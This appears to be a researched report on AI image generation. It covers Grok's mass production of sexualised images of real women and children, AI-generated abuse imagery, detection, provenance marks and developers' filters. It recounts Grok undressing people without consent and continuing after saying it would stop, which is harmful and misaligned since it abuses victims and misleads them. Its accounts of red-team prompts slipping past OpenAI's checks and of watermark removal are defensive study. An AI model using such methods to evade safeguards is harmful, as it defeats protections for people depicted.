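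Use of Grok surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini. From then until 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days. These figures come from *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). Many users asked Grok to undress women and children in real photographs or to put them in bikinis.

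Grok's account soon posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them", according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 3 January 2026). A chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its developer is doing, and the images continued to appear.

On 8 or 9 January (sources differ), X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying users. The number of images fell significantly, but Futurism noted that paying users could still undress people in images. On 14 January, X announced that nobody would be able to use the account to show real people in revealing clothing. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes a further promise to block such images elsewhere in Grok, but only where they are illegal.

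The best evidence of a change comes from *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics. AI Forensics found that about half of the images Grok's account made between 25 December and 1 January showed people in minimal attire. By 13–14 January, the share was below 10%. Most of that drop came before X's second announcement or on the same day, so the paywall, unannounced changes and fading novelty may all have contributed.

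Conger and colleagues found that after the second limit, Grok's account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still made some less revealing pictures of the same kind. The limits didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could make sexual images in private. AI Forensics could still generate sexualised images of individuals on 20 January.

Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves, telling it that the people pictured hadn't consented (Reuters, *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026). In the first round of tests, it produced sexualised images 45 times out of 55, according to Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions*.

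### Why one study found 65% and another 3%

The New York Times used two AI models to examine 525,000 images that Grok posted between 1 and 7 January. One model identified images containing women, and the other classified images as sexual or not. Reporters checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of the posts, or about 1.8 million out of 4.4 million, contained sexualised images of women.

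The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images and, according to Red Hot Cyber, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to assess realism, sexual content and age. CCDH counted an image as sexualised if it showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the images, or 65%, were sexualised.

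CCDH also found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children. Scaling up its results, it estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok made in the period were sexualised, including 23,000 of children. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on only 101 images. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and it is also hard to tell from a picture whether someone is 17 or 19.

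In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) studied a later period and counted conversations instead of images. They collected two million public Grok conversations and analysed the 50,041 with a Grok-generated image that they could still retrieve. A vision-language model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have explicitly requested a sexualised image of a real person and received one. One researcher reviewed all of these and confirmed 1,526.

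| Measurement | Period in 2025–26 | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of images |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 or 9 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65% of images |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Explicit requests to sexualise a real person that Grok fulfilled | 2.94–3.05% of conversations |

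The two January estimates are closer than they look, because CCDH also counted men and children. *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud's earlier count for AI Forensics, found people in minimal attire in 53% of 20,000 images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. That works out to about 43% of all images, close to the Times figure for women.

Fontana's team started collecting data five weeks after X's second limit, when the surge had passed. The later start probably explains much of the gap, since AI Forensics found that the share of people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by mid-January.

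The studies also counted different things. A picture of an invented woman in a swimsuit counts as sexualised under CCDH's definition, but Fontana's team required a real person and an explicit request. Counts of conversations also differ from counts of images, because a conversation counts once even if it contains several sexualised images.

The later study probably missed some cases, but not enough to close the gap. The team couldn't retrieve the images from another 1,436 conversations, some of which X may have removed as abusive. If all of them had qualified, the share would still be below 6%. The vision-language model may also have missed cases. It did well in a check on 200 conversations, but it had flagged half of them, while in the full dataset unflagged conversations outnumber flagged ones by 18 to 1. If it missed one case in every 100 unflagged conversations, the true rate would rise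 to about 4%.

The abuse continued after the limits took effect. Fontana and colleagues found confirmed cases throughout the five weeks, at an average of about 41 a day in their sample alone. They have no data from before the limits, so they can't show how much the limits helped.

### What these figures can show about consent

None of these studies could establish whether the people in the images had consented. The Times and CCDH estimates cover all images that look sexualised, so they may include pictures of people who don't exist and of people who asked for a bikini picture of themselves. The number of non-consensual images must be lower by an unknown amount.

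Fontana's team came closer by examining how users referred to the person in the picture. In 57 of the 1,526 cases, users wrote as though the picture showed them. Excluding those leaves 1,469 cases, the 2.94% in the table. The measure is still indirect, since a user can pretend to be the person in a photograph or have a friend's permission to edit one. But many of the targets were celebrities and politicians, who are very unlikely to have given strangers permission.

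### Who made the images, and of whom

About 86% of the confirmed conversations targeted only one person each, and 81% of all targets appeared to be women. The team used a vision-language model to sort the targets by public role, and classed 25.1% as content creators, 23.9% as celebrities and 22.7% as private individuals. The named targets who appeared most often were in only 28 conversations each.

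The study is good evidence that private individuals are targets, but its estimate of their share, 22.7%, is uncertain. The model's role labels matched human labels only 52% of the time. The human annotators often disagreed too, because a photograph and a short profile may not reveal whether someone is a public figure. Fontana and colleagues consider the estimate conservative, since some private people may have ended up in other categories. But the model could also have classed little-known creators as private individuals, which would make the figure too high.

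The requests came from 839 users, or 4.2% of those who had asked Grok for an image. Nine of them accounted for 309 cases, a fifth of the total. Banning those nine might have prevented many images, but most cases would have remained. Another 669 users appeared only once in the sample, though some had probably made other requests that it didn't include.

Fontana and colleagues also argue that Grok changed how this kind of abuse works. Previously, someone had to find a suitable tool, obtain a photograph, make the image in private and publish it elsewhere. Each step took effort and gave the person a chance to stop. On X, the photograph was often already there, and a single public request to Grok both created the image and published it. The image could appear directly beneath the target's own post, where their followers would see it.

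Independent researchers have had trouble studying this. X turned down the Delft University team's request for data under the European Union's Digital Services Act, so the team collected public posts through X's web interface. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch into sexual images on the platform that didn't come from Grok.

### Undressing apps and downloadable models

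Apps for undressing women in photographs have existed since about 2019. Fontana and colleagues summarise two studies of such services, one of 20 websites (Gibson and colleagues, 2025) and one of 29 apps (Williams, 2025). Many of the websites specifically target women, and some also depict people in sexual positions. The apps' design and marketing encourage users to make such images. The studies describe what the services offer and how they earn money, but not how many images they produce.

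Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest public forums, gives some idea of the scale before Grok. At its peak in 2023, it hosted 43,000 sexual videos depicting 3,800 people, according to research cited by Conger and colleagues. It shut down in 2025. Grok's total was far larger, but many of its images showed people in swimwear, so the comparison is more useful for judging volume than severity.

People can also download a model that someone has fine-tuned, or trained further, to reproduce a particular person's appearance. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found almost 35,000 such models on two public websites, Civitai and Hugging Face. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. About 96% of the models depicted women, ranging from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

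Many, but not all, of the models' descriptions signalled that they were meant for sexual images. A download doesn't show what someone made with a model, how many images they made, or whether they used it at all. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, but it couldn't remove the copies people had already downloaded. Those copies run on users' own computers, so researchers can't sample the images as they sampled Grok's.

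Surveys can cover some of this private use. In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries about deepfake pornography, and 2.2% said they had been victims. The true share could be higher, because people often don't know that someone has made such an image of them. The survey also predates the Grok episode.

### Images of children

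The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, finds child sexual abuse material (CSAM) online and works to get it removed. In the first half of 2026, it assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as CSAM under British law (*AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*, 2026). *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives 4,512 for the whole of 2025, so the monthly average nearly tripled. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender.

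These figures cover only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026). The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives a separate total for 2025 of 8,029 images and videos, 14% more than in 2024. Most of the change was in video. Analysts found 3,440 AI-generated videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026).

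The two years' figures imply that the number of still images fell from around 7,000 to about 4,600, then rose sharply in the first half of 2026 to a level well above 2024's. These figures depend on where analysts look and what people report, so they don't measure how much material exists.

AI-generated material is still a small part of what the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) handles. Of its 312,030 confirmed reports in 2025, 491 contained realistic AI imagery, up from 193 in 2024, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*. That is about one report in 600, though a single report can contain many images. Among AI videos, 65% fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other videos, according to *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* (Jacques, 2026).

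Some of this material shows identifiable children, and some of those children ask for help. Young people in the UK can report nude or sexual images of themselves through Report Remove, which the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) runs with the helpline Childline. According to the IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026), the service received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 that included at least one image the child believed to be fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Analysts confirmed that the imagery in 268 of the 2026 reports was legally CSAM, up from 221 in all of 2025.

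"Fake" here includes images edited without AI, and the children themselves decide whether to mark an image as fake. They have only been able to do so since 2025, so some of the increase may come from more children using that option. These reports are still closer to a count of victims than the image totals are, because each one comes from a child who has found, or fears, such a picture of themselves.

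The IWF also linked some material to Grok. Users had generated sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13 with Grok's standalone app, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample, 29% were still on X on 15 January, as reported in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*.

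### Abuse images in the training data

Photographs of real abuse have also ended up in the data used to train image generators. LAION-5B, a public dataset from the German non-profit LAION, pairs links to 5.85 billion images on the web with their captions. Developers trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on parts of it.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 3,226 entries in an AI training dataset that he suspected of pointing to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), about one in every 1.8 million. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. His report, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, describes how he compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images and used other software to find more candidates. The search probably missed some, since many links no longer worked and fingerprints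 can only match images that investigators already know about.

LAION took the dataset offline that month. In August 2024, it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from the IWF and other organisations. The same month, the company Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face. These steps did not affect copies of the dataset and model that people had already saved.

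It is unclear how much these images changed what the models can produce. Thiel thought they probably had some influence, especially where the same image appeared repeatedly, which fits the evidence that the pictures models memorise are mostly ones duplicated in the training data. But generators can also combine what they learned from separate images, so removing every known abuse image from the training data wouldn't ensure that a model can't make new ones. There is still a reason to remove them, because each copy of a real abuse image further violates the child in it.

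### What happens to victims

Much of the evidence on harm comes from interviews and support services. McGlynn and colleagues (2021), cited by Fontana and colleagues, interviewed 75 people and found that sexual image abuse can cause immediate distress, isolation, and a lasting break in victims' relationships and sense of safety. That research covers such abuse in general and predates today's generators, so it can't show whether fake images do more or less damage than real ones.

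People targeted with fakes describe similar distress. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, the British children's charity that runs Childline, says that children who call about faked images are often frightened, ashamed and unsure where to turn. The Internet Watch Foundation warns that others can use the images to blackmail them. In *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, it also points out that generated material can revictimise people whose real abuse images were used to make it.

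Some users seem to have wanted to humiliate people as much as to sexualise them. Indicator reports that Grok edited a photograph of a Holocaust survivor to add a swastika bikini, and fulfilled requests for scenes suggesting physical assault. People without an X account can also be targeted because anyone can post a picture of them, as the researcher Riana Pfefferkorn explains in PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*.

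Victims also struggle to stop the images. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, has sued over sexual images of her made by Grok. She says it kept producing them after replying that she had not consented and that it would stop. In a 2024 audit by Qiwei and colleagues, which Fontana's team also describes, X removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity within three weeks, but promptly removed those reported for copyright infringement.

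A fake can also hurt someone without deceiving anyone. A well-known chatbot's account posted the pictures on X, often below the requests that produced them, so viewers had every reason to know they were generated. One woman still replied to an image of herself, "I didn't give you my permission". Labeling such an image as AI-generated may stop people from believing it is real, but it doesn't undo the humiliation of strangers seeing it.

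## Do generated images deceive people, and can they be marked?

In several recent experiments, people did little better than chance at recognising images from new generators. Automatic detectors often fail on images from generators missing from their training data. Generated images have fooled people in documented cases, but there is little evidence on how much they have changed public beliefs. Many companies now mark their generators' images with signed metadata, an invisible watermark, or both. A screenshot removes the metadata, and people who run open-weight models can skip the marking.

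### Telling photographs from generated images

Images from newer generators are harder to spot. American adults recognise about 71% of images from early versions of Midjourney but only 54% of images from models released since 2025, compared with the 50% they would get by guessing (Das, *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, published by the research group Epoch AI).

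Other experiments broadly fit this trend. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) used earlier diffusion models, and its participants recognised 76% of the generated images and 74% of the real photographs. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) tested 165 people on portraits from Midjourney v7, and they got 54% right overall. Pavão had chosen the most convincing of several attempts at each prompt, which made the test harder, but someone posting a fake would do the same.

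Two experiments with faces from ChatGPT gave very different results. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 1,667 adults were right 85% of the time on a mixture of real photographs and portraits from GPT-4o and Imagen 3. Accuracy fell from about 88% among people in their twenties to 66% among those in their sixties. But in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025), 110 people identified only about 20% of ChatGPT's faces as AI-generated, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

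Both teams took their real photographs from the same public collection, so the difference probably lies in the procedure. Kim's participants first practised on four images and were told the right answers. Kramer's participants had no practice, and the researchers had adjusted the colour, brightness, contrast and blur of each generated face to match a real photograph. ChatGPT's unedited portraits may have had a recognisable look that participants could learn from a few examples. If so, a forger could remove much of it with a basic photo editor.

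A generator's release date is only a rough guide to how easily people can recognise its images. Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025), in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, showed 104 people landscapes, buildings and interiors from five open-weight models. Participants recognised 87% of the images from Kolors as generated, 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev, and 74% of those from FLUX.1-schnell, a faster model released at the same time as FLUX.1-dev. However, each model supplied only five images, and some were much harder to recognise than others. The team estimates that its 5,200 judgements carry about as much information as 197 independent ones.

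| Experiment | Generators | Generated images recognised | Real photographs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Characterizing Photorealism* | Earlier diffusion models | 76% | 74% |
| Högemann and colleagues | Five open-weight models | 68% | 59% |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4o, Imagen 3 | 85% | 86% |
| Kramer and colleagues | ChatGPT, adjusted by hand | 20% | 62% |
| Pavão | Midjourney v7, hand-picked | 52% | 56% |

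How well people spot generated images also depends on the subject. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues report an overall success rate of 62% across about 287,000 judgements by more than 12,500 players of a Microsoft quiz. Players did best on portraits and worst on natural and urban landscapes, which have no hands or faces to check.

People are also poor judges of their own ability to spot generated images. Participants in the study by Högemann and colleagues were almost as confident about images from FLUX.1-dev as about those from the other models, and the more confident they were about a FLUX.1-dev image, the more often they were wrong. ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) reports overconfidence in a group of 125 people that included 36 with exceptional face-recognition ability.

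Looking for longer seems to help. Pavão found that quick answers were close to random and that accuracy improved with viewing time, although the people who took longer may have been better at the task. Participants took about seven seconds per image on average and knew that some were fake. Someone scrolling through a news feed has less time and less reason to be suspicious.

### Automatic detectors

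Some general-purpose AI models now beat people at telling generated portraits from real photographs. Kim and colleagues gave 19 vision-language models the same portraits and four practice examples. None of the 14 models they tested in June 2026 clearly beat adults in their twenties. A month later, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with the young adults' average of 88.5%. Claude Fable 5 recognised all 132 generated portraits but also called 22.7% of the real photographs fake.

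Such errors matter a great deal when most images are real. A newspaper might check 1,000 pictures, of which ten are generated. At the rates above, Claude Fable 5 would catch all ten but also flag about 225 genuine photographs, so only 4% of the flagged pictures would be fakes. GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrongly flagged about one real photograph in 66, would catch around nine of the ten fakes and flag about 15 genuine pictures, so most of its flagged pictures would still be real.

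The models were also less consistent than you would expect from their scores. When the researchers changed the practice examples, the average model changed its answer at least once on about a quarter of the images. Some of these changes were ordinary variation between runs.

Specialised detectors look for statistical traces that generators leave in texture, colour and fine detail. They can be very accurate on familiar generators. *GenShield* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 94.9% on a benchmark that covers mostly GANs and early diffusion models, such as StyleGAN and DALL·E 2.

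Detectors like these can fail almost completely on recent generators. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 126,600 images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026, and an equal number of real photographs. They tested 15 published detectors as their developers released them, and most scored close to 50%. Three labelled almost every image real, recognising at least 99% of the real photographs but at most 0.2% of the generated images.

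Much of the problem was outdated training data. After Ding and colleagues retrained the detectors on 12,660 images from their own collection, a 2020 design improved from 52.8% to 84.8%. Their new detector reached 88.5%, but it scored 69.8% and 68.3% on two other collections without further training. Another detector, LTD, fell from 87.1% to 51.9% on one of these collections, where it labelled 90% of the real photographs as generated.

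Other results are more encouraging. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tested five detectors on 14 recent generators, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro. The best detector scored a random generated image higher than a random real one 93.4% of the time, and the other four did so 82.5% to 88.8% of the time. These figures aren't comparable with accuracy, which depends on the cutoff score chosen for calling an image fake, and a cutoff that suits one generator may not suit the next. A detector's result is therefore weak evidence by itself, but a good reason to investigate a picture further.

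### False news pictures and forged documents

The best-known cases involve news. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread through verified social media accounts and caused brief fluctuations in financial markets, as Högemann and colleagues recount. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) cites fact checks of generated pictures of aircraft landing at a burning Beirut airport and of Jeffrey Epstein beside a pool with prominent figures. A fact check is good evidence that an image circulated, but it doesn't show how many people believed it or acted on it.

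Fakes of this kind are easy to obtain. In October, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) published *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, which repeated a test they had run that spring for the Brennan Center, an American policy institute. They again asked six image generators for fake election images and found real safety improvements at only one company. The test measures what the generators will make, not what people have used them for.

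Forged paperwork gets less attention but may be a more practical use of generated images. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents detected that September by AppZen, up from none a year earlier. AppZen sells software for checking expense claims, so it benefits from concern about such fraud, and it can count only the forgeries it catches. *AI images are more convincing than ever* (Li, 2026), an opinion piece, warns of a similar problem in science, with generated images reaching academic journals.

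Some researchers doubt that better fakes will increase misinformation much. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argue that demand is the limiting factor. Most people see little misinformation, and the minority who seek it out already have more than they can read. A false story also doesn't need a realistic fake, since a real photograph from a different war with a new caption is often enough. *AMMeBa* (2024), Nicholas Dufour and colleagues' study of about 136,000 fact checks, supports this last point. It found that generated images increased rapidly from the spring of 2023, but genuine images in a false context remained more common.

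This argument is fairly convincing for political persuasion, though the evidence comes from a time when generators were worse. It doesn't apply to forged receipts, because a receipt only has to fool one accountant and, unlike a false news story, doesn't need an audience that wants to believe it.

Generated images can also discredit genuine ones, and demand doesn't limit that harm. Once people know that any photograph could be fake, anyone embarrassed by a real one can deny it, which is known as the liar's dividend. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to fake the crowd in a genuine photograph. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues tested the effect of false denials in survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation gained support when the evidence was a written report, but not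 when it was a video. The experiments predate today's video generators, so video may no longer offer the same protection against false denials.

Telling people to distrust everything would make this worse. *Who Bears the Costs of Fake AI Images and Misinformation Online?* (Russell, 2026) describes communication research on the limits and drawbacks of relying on each person to be constantly sceptical. A viewer who doubts every picture will believe fewer fakes but also reject more real evidence, much as Claude Fable 5 did with the portraits. Marking images at their source could spare viewers some of this guesswork.

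### Signed metadata

C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, maintains an open standard for attaching a signed record to a file. The records are also called Content Credentials. When a generator makes an image, the process is roughly as follows:

1. The generator's software writes down how it made the image, including the name of the tool and the fact that it used AI.
2. It calculates a hash of the image, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single pixel.
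3. It signs the record and the hash with a private key that only the company holds.
4. It stores the record, the signature and a certificate identifying the company in the image file.

To check the image, a program recalculates the hash and compares it with the signed one. It uses the public key in the certificate to confirm that the signature was made with the matching private key, and checks that the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts. If someone has changed the picture or the record, the check fails. Editing software that supports the standard can add a new signed record of its changes.

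A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nothing has changed since, but not that the scene in a photograph really happened. Cameras can also sign pictures, so the standard can help a photographer defend a genuine image against a claim that it is fake.

The weakness of this method is that the record is separate from the picture. A screenshot copies the pixels into a new file without the record. Social platforms can also lose the record when they re-encode uploaded images (*Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms*, 2026). An image without a record could therefore be an ordinary photograph, a generated image that has lost its record, or one from a generator that doesn't sign its images.

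### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark is a pattern in the pixels themselves, so it can survive a screenshot. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's system. An encoder network slightly changes a finished image, and a matching decoder later checks for those changes. Because the encoder works on finished images, it can mark the output of any generator.

In published designs of this type, developers train the encoder to hide a string of bits (ones and zeros) in an image and the decoder to recover it. They train the two networks together, and crop, compress or blur the marked image before it reaches the decoder, so the encoder learns to spread the message across the picture in a form that survives such changes. Training also penalises visible differences from the original.

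*The Stable Signature* (2023), by Pierre Fernandez and colleagues at Meta and Inria, puts the mark into the generator instead. The team retrained the decoder that turns Stable Diffusion's latent grid into pixels, so that every image it produced carried the same 48-bit message.

No decoder reads every bit correctly after an image has been compressed or cropped, so the developer has to decide how many matching bits are enough. An unmarked photograph also produces 48 bits, and each has about an even chance of matching by luck. If the bits are independent, the probability of at least $k$ matches is

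$$P(M \ge k) = \frac{1}{2^{48}} \sum_{i=k}^{48} \binom{48}{i}.$$

Requiring 36 matches gives a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 2,800. At that rate, a platform that checked a billion unmarked photographs would wrongly label around 359,000 of them. Requiring 41 matches lowers the rate to about 1 in 3.2 million, or roughly 312 wrong labels per billion.

The stricter rule misses more marked images. If compression has a 10% chance of flipping each bit of the hidden message, the 36-match rule still catches 99.9% of marked images, while the 41-match rule catches about 90%. A longer message would allow a better compromise but is harder to hide. The bits read from real photographs may not behave like fair coin tosses, so developers also have to measure the false-alarm rate on large collections of unmarked images. *SynthID-Image* discusses a third answer, in which the system gives no verdict.

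Watermarks generally withstand everyday changes much better than deliberate attacks. Fernandez's team reported that their system recognised more than 90% of its images after cropping to a tenth of the original area, with a false-alarm rate below one in a million. But in a 2024 competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, the winning team removed about 96% of the watermarks with little loss of image quality. Attackers may also try to discredit a genuine photograph by copying a watermark onto it. Watermarks are therefore useful for identifying the huge number of images that people share without trying to hide their origin, but much less useful against a determined forger.

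### Who marks images, and who shows the labels

OpenAI began adding C2PA metadata to DALL·E 3's images in 2024. When it released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, it also added an invisible watermark that it could check with internal tools. In May, it announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) that it would use Google's SynthID on images from ChatGPT, Codex and its programming interface. The two methods complement each other because metadata can hold more information and a watermark is more likely to survive.

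OpenAI also opened a website where anyone can upload an image and check it for both marks. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* notes that the tool covers only images from OpenAI. Finding no marks means very little, because OpenAI warns that the image may have lost them, or may come from an older OpenAI model or another company's generator.

Other developers also mark images. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) collected files from several companies' tools for an experiment on social media labels. Its images from Grok, ChatGPT and Runway all contained C2PA metadata, and those from ChatGPT and Runway also had SynthID watermarks. None of these images had a visible watermark, so an ordinary viewer would depend on a platform to read the hidden marks and display a label.

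Platforms often fail to label AI-generated content. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found nine that say they look for embedded signals, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. But when the publication Indicator uploaded 516 AI-generated posts to several large platforms in 2025, only about 30% were correctly labelled. Some platforms may have improved since then, and the European Union's new labelling rules give them a reason to. Wrong labels on human-made work are also hard to correct, as only Pinterest and Vimeo offered a way to appeal when such work was labelled as AI-generated.

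Images from open-weight models are harder to mark reliably, because people who run the models on their own computers can skip the marking step, just as they can avoid a company's checks on prompts and images. The original code for Stable Diffusion included a watermark, but users could disable it by removing a single line. *The Stable Signature* builds the mark into the model's weights, which makes it harder to disable, but users can still retrain or replace the part that adds it. Open-weight models are only about a year behind the best closed ones in blind votes, so people can use them to make realistic images without a mark.

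### Whether labels change what people believe

Labelling a generated image makes people less likely to believe the claim it accompanies, whether that claim is false or true. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found this in a survey of more than 1,300 people in the United States and the European Union, who judged claims accompanied by real or generated images. A charity that illustrates an accurate warning about flooding with a labelled AI image may therefore lose some of its readers' trust.

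The survey also found that labeling AI-generated images made false claims seem more credible when they appeared with real, unlabeled photographs. People seem to treat the absence of a label as a sign that a post is accurate, although a label indicates only how the picture was made. Misleading posts often use real photographs. For example, an old photograph of a flood, posted as if it were taken yesterday, would correctly carry no AI label, and some viewers would trust it more for that reason.

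## How do developers stop harmful images, and how well does it work?

A company that runs its own image generator can filter the training data, refuse a request before the model starts on it, and check the finished picture before the user sees it. In OpenAI's tests, about one hostile prompt in 100 still produced an image that broke the company's rules. The checks on requests and finished pictures depend on the company controlling the computer that makes the image, so they offer little protection once people can download the model. Developers can also change the model to remove a concept, but researchers have often restored the removed concepts.

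### From the training data to the finished picture

A user might upload a photograph of a neighbour and ask ChatGPT to put the neighbour in a swimsuit. OpenAI says its system for ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, could stop this at several points.

Developers can first intervene by filtering the training data. OpenAI uses classifiers to exclude or reduce harmful material, including sexual images of minors, on the theory that a model is bad at drawing things that rarely appear in its training data. Filtering has side effects. In *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022), OpenAI reported that removing sexual and violent images had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in its captions by 14%, but that of "man" by only 6%. It compensated by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. Stability AI filtered adult content so strictly for Stable Diffusion 2.0 that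 it also removed many ordinary pictures of people. Users complained, and the company loosened the filter for version 2.1 two weeks later.

Image generators can combine things they learned separately. Thorn, an American child-protection organisation, therefore advises developers not to put pictures of children and adult sexual content in the same training set, even when every picture is legal.

A language model first checks the prompt against OpenAI's policies and can refuse it. If the prompt passes, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, checks the text again along with any uploaded image. OpenAI trained this model to read both text and pictures and reason about the rules. The September version also considers the prompt and the uploaded image together. For example, a portrait of a neighbour and a request for a swimsuit picture are each harmless alone but may be harmful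 in combination.

Finally, the safety reasoning model examines the generated image, and the user doesn't receive it if the model finds a violation. This image check is needed because a prompt doesn't fully determine the image, so an innocent description can produce a bad result. The prompt check is still useful because the intended use of an image may not be clear from the image alone.

### Two routes to the same failure rate

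In April 2026, OpenAI published unusually detailed figures for ChatGPT Images 2.0. It wrote 3,112 prompts meant to produce forbidden images, let the model generate the images, and worked out which ones each check would have stopped. An automated grader judged each image ten times and used the consensus to decide whether it broke the rules.

The model has an instant mode and a thinking mode, which reasons about the request before generating an image. Thinking mode produced so few violating images on the first run that OpenAI repeated the prompts to collect more.

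| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

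Judged by the catch rate alone, thinking mode looks much worse, since the checks missed one violating image in eight instead of one in 25. But a user gets a forbidden image only if the model makes one and the checks then miss it. The overall failure rate is the product of the two:

$$\text{instant: } 0.220 \times 0.039 \approx 0.009, \qquad \text{thinking: } 0.067 \times 0.125 \approx 0.008.$$

OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn hostile requests into safe ones where it can, so it made violating images less than a third as often as instant mode. The prompt check caught fewer than half of the violating images it did make, compared with about three quarters in instant mode, probably because the remaining ones came from prompts that looked harmless.

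Checking the prompt as well as the image helped in both modes. In instant mode, the prompt check caught 60 of the 87 images that the image check missed, leaving 27 to get through. If the two checks made their mistakes independently, only about 20 would have got through, so they tend to miss the same images.

These figures also depend on the grader. If it failed to recognise a violation, the image counted as safe, whatever the checks did.

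### Did the next version do better?

In September, OpenAI ran a new test on the two Images 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 for comparison. Sunburst showed a violating image for 1.09% of hostile prompts and Flare for 1.41%, against 1.64% for Images 2.0. The rate for Images 2.0 had been about half that in an April test, so results from different tests aren't comparable, even for the same model.

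| Category of prompt | Sunburst: harmless image | Sunburst: blocked | Sunburst: violating image shown | Images 2.0: violating image shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 1.06% |
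| Wrongdoing, violent or not | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 2.45% |
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.64% |

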